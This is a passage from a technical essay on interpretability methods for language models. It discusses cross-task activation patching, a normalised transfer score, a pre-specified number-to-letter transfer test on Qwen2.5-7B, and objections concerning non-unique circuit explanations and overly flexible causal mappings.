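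When Quirke patched the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But a control patch that did not change the requested operation raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying general context rather than an instruction to add. Quirke ran this test on about half of the combinations of three models and five kinds of question, and none of those tested showed a clean transfer of the operation.

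Shared words can also make a transfer look more general than it is. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copied head outputs from prompts with ten examples of the ABA pattern into prompts with one. Accuracy rose from 17% to 88%, but copying only the outputs of the retrieval heads, which fetch the answer word, raised it to 67%. The two prompts had an example in common, so the copied outputs might have carried particular words as well as the rule. A further control tested for this by using the same rule with entirely different words.

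Researchers should also report each direction of transfer separately, because an average can hide differences between them. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) describes moving part of a model's internal state between problems about months and problems about hours. In Llama models, moving it from hours to months improved performance compared with the unmodified model, but moving it from months to hours reduced performance.

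### A transfer score

A raw success rate is hard to interpret, because a patch can fail even between two prompts for the same task. A normalised score allows for this:

transfer score = (cross-task effect − control) / (same-task effect − control)

All three effects should come from the same recipient task. Take some illustrative figures. A patch from another prompt for the same task produces the intended answer 80% of the time, a patch from a different task 50%, and a control patch 10%. The score is

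(50 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 40/70 ≈ 0.57

A score of 1 means that a patch from the other task works as well as one from the same task, and 0 means it works no better than the control. The score depends heavily on which control is used. If the 10% control rate came from random vectors but a patch from the wrong task succeeded 40% of the time, using the wrong-task patch as the control would lower the score to 10/40 = 0.25. The score is also unstable when the same-task effect barely exceeds the control. With a same-task effect of 12% and a control of 10%, changing the cross-task effect by one percentage point moves the score by 0.5.

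A score of 0.57 can arise in several ways, so it does not show that 57% of the algorithm is shared. The two tasks might use one computation that the patch activates imperfectly, or two computations with some steps in common. The patch might also work perfectly on some items and never on others, which researchers would only notice by looking at the items separately.

A score of zero is also ambiguous, because two tasks can share a computation even if the model represents their requests differently. For example, the model might represent a request as the vector v in one task and as Rv in the other, where R is a rotation. If it undoes the rotation before carrying out the request, both tasks use the same computation from then on. But inserting v into the second task would fail, because the model would undo a rotation that was never applied.

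This problem is probably worse between models. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a failed attempt to move states between two independently trained models through a single linear map. The translated states were much further from the states they replaced than substitutes from the same model usually are. The failure may therefore come from the translation rather than a difference in how the models compute the answer.

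The recipient prompt can also override the patch. In one of Quirke's experiments, a function vector raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Reports of a failed transfer should also include the largest effect the data allow. Quirke found no successes in 32 attempts to switch an operation inside a longer calculation, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 11%.

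### A pre-specified test with numbers and letters

In August 2026, Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, reported a test that follows much of this procedure. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the tasks used three sets of 16 items: the integers from 0 to 15, the letters from a to p, and the binary strings from 0000 to 1111. Numbering the positions in each set from 0 to 15, the operations were

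next(x) = x + 1, previous(x) = x − 1, mirror(x) = 15 − x

where the first two wrap around at the ends. To transfer an operation from numbers to letters, Shan recorded the residual-stream vector h for the same number under two instructions and took the difference:

Δ(x) = h(previous, x) − h(next, x)

She added this difference to the vector for a letter five places further along, in a prompt that asked for the next letter. For the number 3, the matching letter is "i", at position 8 if "a" is 0. The model would normally answer "j", but a successful transfer should move the answer towards "h". The five-place shift helps to separate the operation from the answer, because the number before 3 is 2, and a patch that carried only that position would favour "c".

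Shan measured recovery, which is how far the patch moved the model from preferring "j" to preferring "h". A recovery of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the model preferred "h" as strongly as when the prompt asked for the previous letter. The controls were a difference between the wrong operations, 32 random vectors of the same length, and four patches that should change nothing.

The 36 candidates combined two prompt wordings, three pairs of sets and six ordered pairs of operations. Shan fixed this list, the controls and the success criteria in advance. The first stage, construction, also selected layers 20 and 21 of the model's 28 layers (counting from zero) for all the candidates. These layers came just before patches began to transfer the answer itself. The second stage, confirmation, used the same layers on inputs that had been inaccessible until then.

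Of the 36 candidates, five passed construction and three passed confirmation, but only one passed both. That candidate was the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, under the more detailed of the two wordings. In confirmation, its average recovery was 0.55, which was 0.52 above the random vectors and 0.27 above the wrong-operation control (0.37 in one direction and 0.16 in the other). The p-value was 0.007 after correction for the 36 candidates.

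The wrong-operation control alone achieved a recovery of about 0.29, so only around half of the effect was specific to the operation. Shan's four effect measures do not determine a transfer score, because none of them compares this transfer with transfer within a single set. With the wrong operation as the control, the score would be 0.37 if transfer between letters had a recovery of 1, and 0.65 if it had a recovery of 0.7.

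Confirmation did not measure 30 of the other 35 candidates because the model did not answer the underlying questions reliably enough, so the 35 cannot all be counted as evidence against shared operations. Repeating the test of the successful candidate with different patching software gave the same effects, which makes a software error less likely but adds no independent data. The study covers only one model, and Shan recorded the plan privately rather than in a public registry.

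The result supports some sharing between numbers and letters, but a third algorithm could also explain it. The difference between the two instructions might encode only the request for "the previous one", and the model might then find the answer in a separate list for each set. The two tasks would then share a representation of the request, as many few-shot tasks appear to, but not the step that carries it out. To test that step, researchers would have to patch the components that move from one position to another while keeping the request the same.

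### Varying the task, architecture and objective

A transfer test within one model cannot show why the tasks share a computation. To learn why, researchers need to run the same test on a grid of models and tasks in which neighbouring cells differ in only one respect. The matched comparisons of architectures and training objectives cover parts of such a grid, but they do not include the same transfer test across all of it.

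A small version of the test could use four tasks: recalling capitals, recalling past tenses, and copying each kind of answer from a prompt that contains it. The comparisons below would separate the main factors.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals and past tenses | The relation | The model and whether the answer is in the prompt |
| Recalling and copying capitals | Whether the answer is in the prompt | The model and the relation |
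| Transformer and state space model | The architecture | The objective, data and number of parameters |
| Next-token and masked training, both using earlier text only | The objective | The architecture and visible text |
| Masked training with earlier text only and with both sides | The visible text | The architecture and objective |
| Several random seeds | The starting weights and order of the data | Everything else |

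This gives three kinds of transformer and two kinds of state space model. With five seeds each, there are 25 models. Testing every task as both source and recipient takes 16 measurements per model, or 400 in total. Each transfer stays inside one model, so the researchers would compare the pattern of scores across models without translating vectors between them.

The seeds are necessary because chance can change the mechanism a network learns. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks on the same task, and all reached 100% accuracy. At a 90% threshold, ten needed two units to carry the relevant information, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Quirke trained a small transformer on addition and subtraction with three seeds. All three networks learned both operations perfectly, but only one formed a compact state that could reliably switch the operation in another prompt. A researcher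 who trained only one model per cell could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the architecture.

The test also has to hold model size constant. In experiments by He and colleagues, recalling capitals took exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but exactly three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

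The hypotheses predict different patterns:

| Hypothesis | Expected transfer scores |
|---|---|
| One algorithm for all four tasks | High between all tasks, in every kind of model |
| One algorithm for recall and another for copying | High within recall and within copying, low between them |
| A separate algorithm for each task | Low between all tasks, although same-task patches work |
| The architecture selects the algorithm | One pattern in transformers and another in state space models, under each objective |
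| The objective selects the algorithm | A pattern that changes with the objective in both architectures |
| Chance in training selects the algorithm | As much variation between seeds as between kinds of model |
| A shared template only | Low between tasks, although separate tests find the same order of stages in each |

Architecture and objective may also interact. For example, masked training might change the pattern in transformers but not in state space models, and researchers would miss this if they tried the new objective on only one architecture. They would also still need to check whether low scores come from different interfaces. For the copying tasks, they could vary the wording while keeping the relation fixed. If transfer fails even between two wordings of the same task, a low score between two tasks does not show that those tasks use different algorithms.

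### Several explanations can pass the same test

One objection is that even a successful test may not identify a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "only the first is 1, or only the second is". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively.

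Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also looked for places where the network might implement either of two rival algorithms, and found 159 mappings that passed the interchange tests perfectly, including some for each algorithm. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

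Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where a symmetry of the model turns one explanation into another that is equally simple, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between them.

One could reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if researchers can use it to predict and control the model's behaviour. A test of generality only has to rule out hypotheses that predict different results on the held-out tasks. If two explanations make the same predictions on every available test, researchers can still claim what they have in common. Exclusive-or is also an unusually hard case for this approach because it has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so there is almost nothing new to predict.

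Adding tasks may also narrow the range of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four functions, but not clearly after that. Language models perform far more tasks, but nobody has shown that this leaves only one explanation. The reply therefore weakens the objection when researchers compare specific hypotheses, but it does not establish that any of them is the model's true algorithm.

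### Flexible mappings can fit almost any algorithm

Another objection concerns the translation between a model's vectors and the values in a causal model. If two tasks use different interfaces, researchers may have to learn a translation such as the rotation R. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm for a task can fit any network that solves it if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. The main conditions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and can still lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's intermediate values.

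A sufficiently flexible map can recognise each input from its vector and assign whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. It can then choose a new vector that makes the network give the required answer, so the researchers attribute to the network a computation that the map performs.

This can happen in practice, even in networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues fitted nonlinear maps between an algorithm for the "John and Mary" task and Pythia models with random weights. Interventions using these maps had the predicted effect 100% of the time. In Pythia-410m, an eight-layer nonlinear map worked almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The success of linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely.

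Allowing only linear maps is not a complete solution, because a model may represent some information nonlinearly and a linear map can still produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. More flexible maps increase the risk. One made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

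*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) responds to the proof by distinguishing between implementing an algorithm and being well explained by it. With an unrestricted map, a network may implement an algorithm in a minimal sense, but this does not make the algorithm a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs and new versions of the task. For example, if a network compares pairs by whether they match, the same intermediate value should still work when arrows replace the original shapes.

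Sutter and colleagues found that their nonlinear maps worked on new prompts that reused the names from training but failed on prompts with entirely different names. An ordinary held-out set would not have revealed this failure, so the test items have to differ from the training items in whatever way the algorithm is claimed to generalize.

The same standard applies to a map between the interfaces of two tasks. Researchers can fit the map on some relations, freeze it, and test it on relations and words not used in the fitting. They can also repeat the procedure on an untrained network and with a deliberately wrong algorithm. If the map also succeeds in these controls, its success on the trained model is not evidence of a shared computation.
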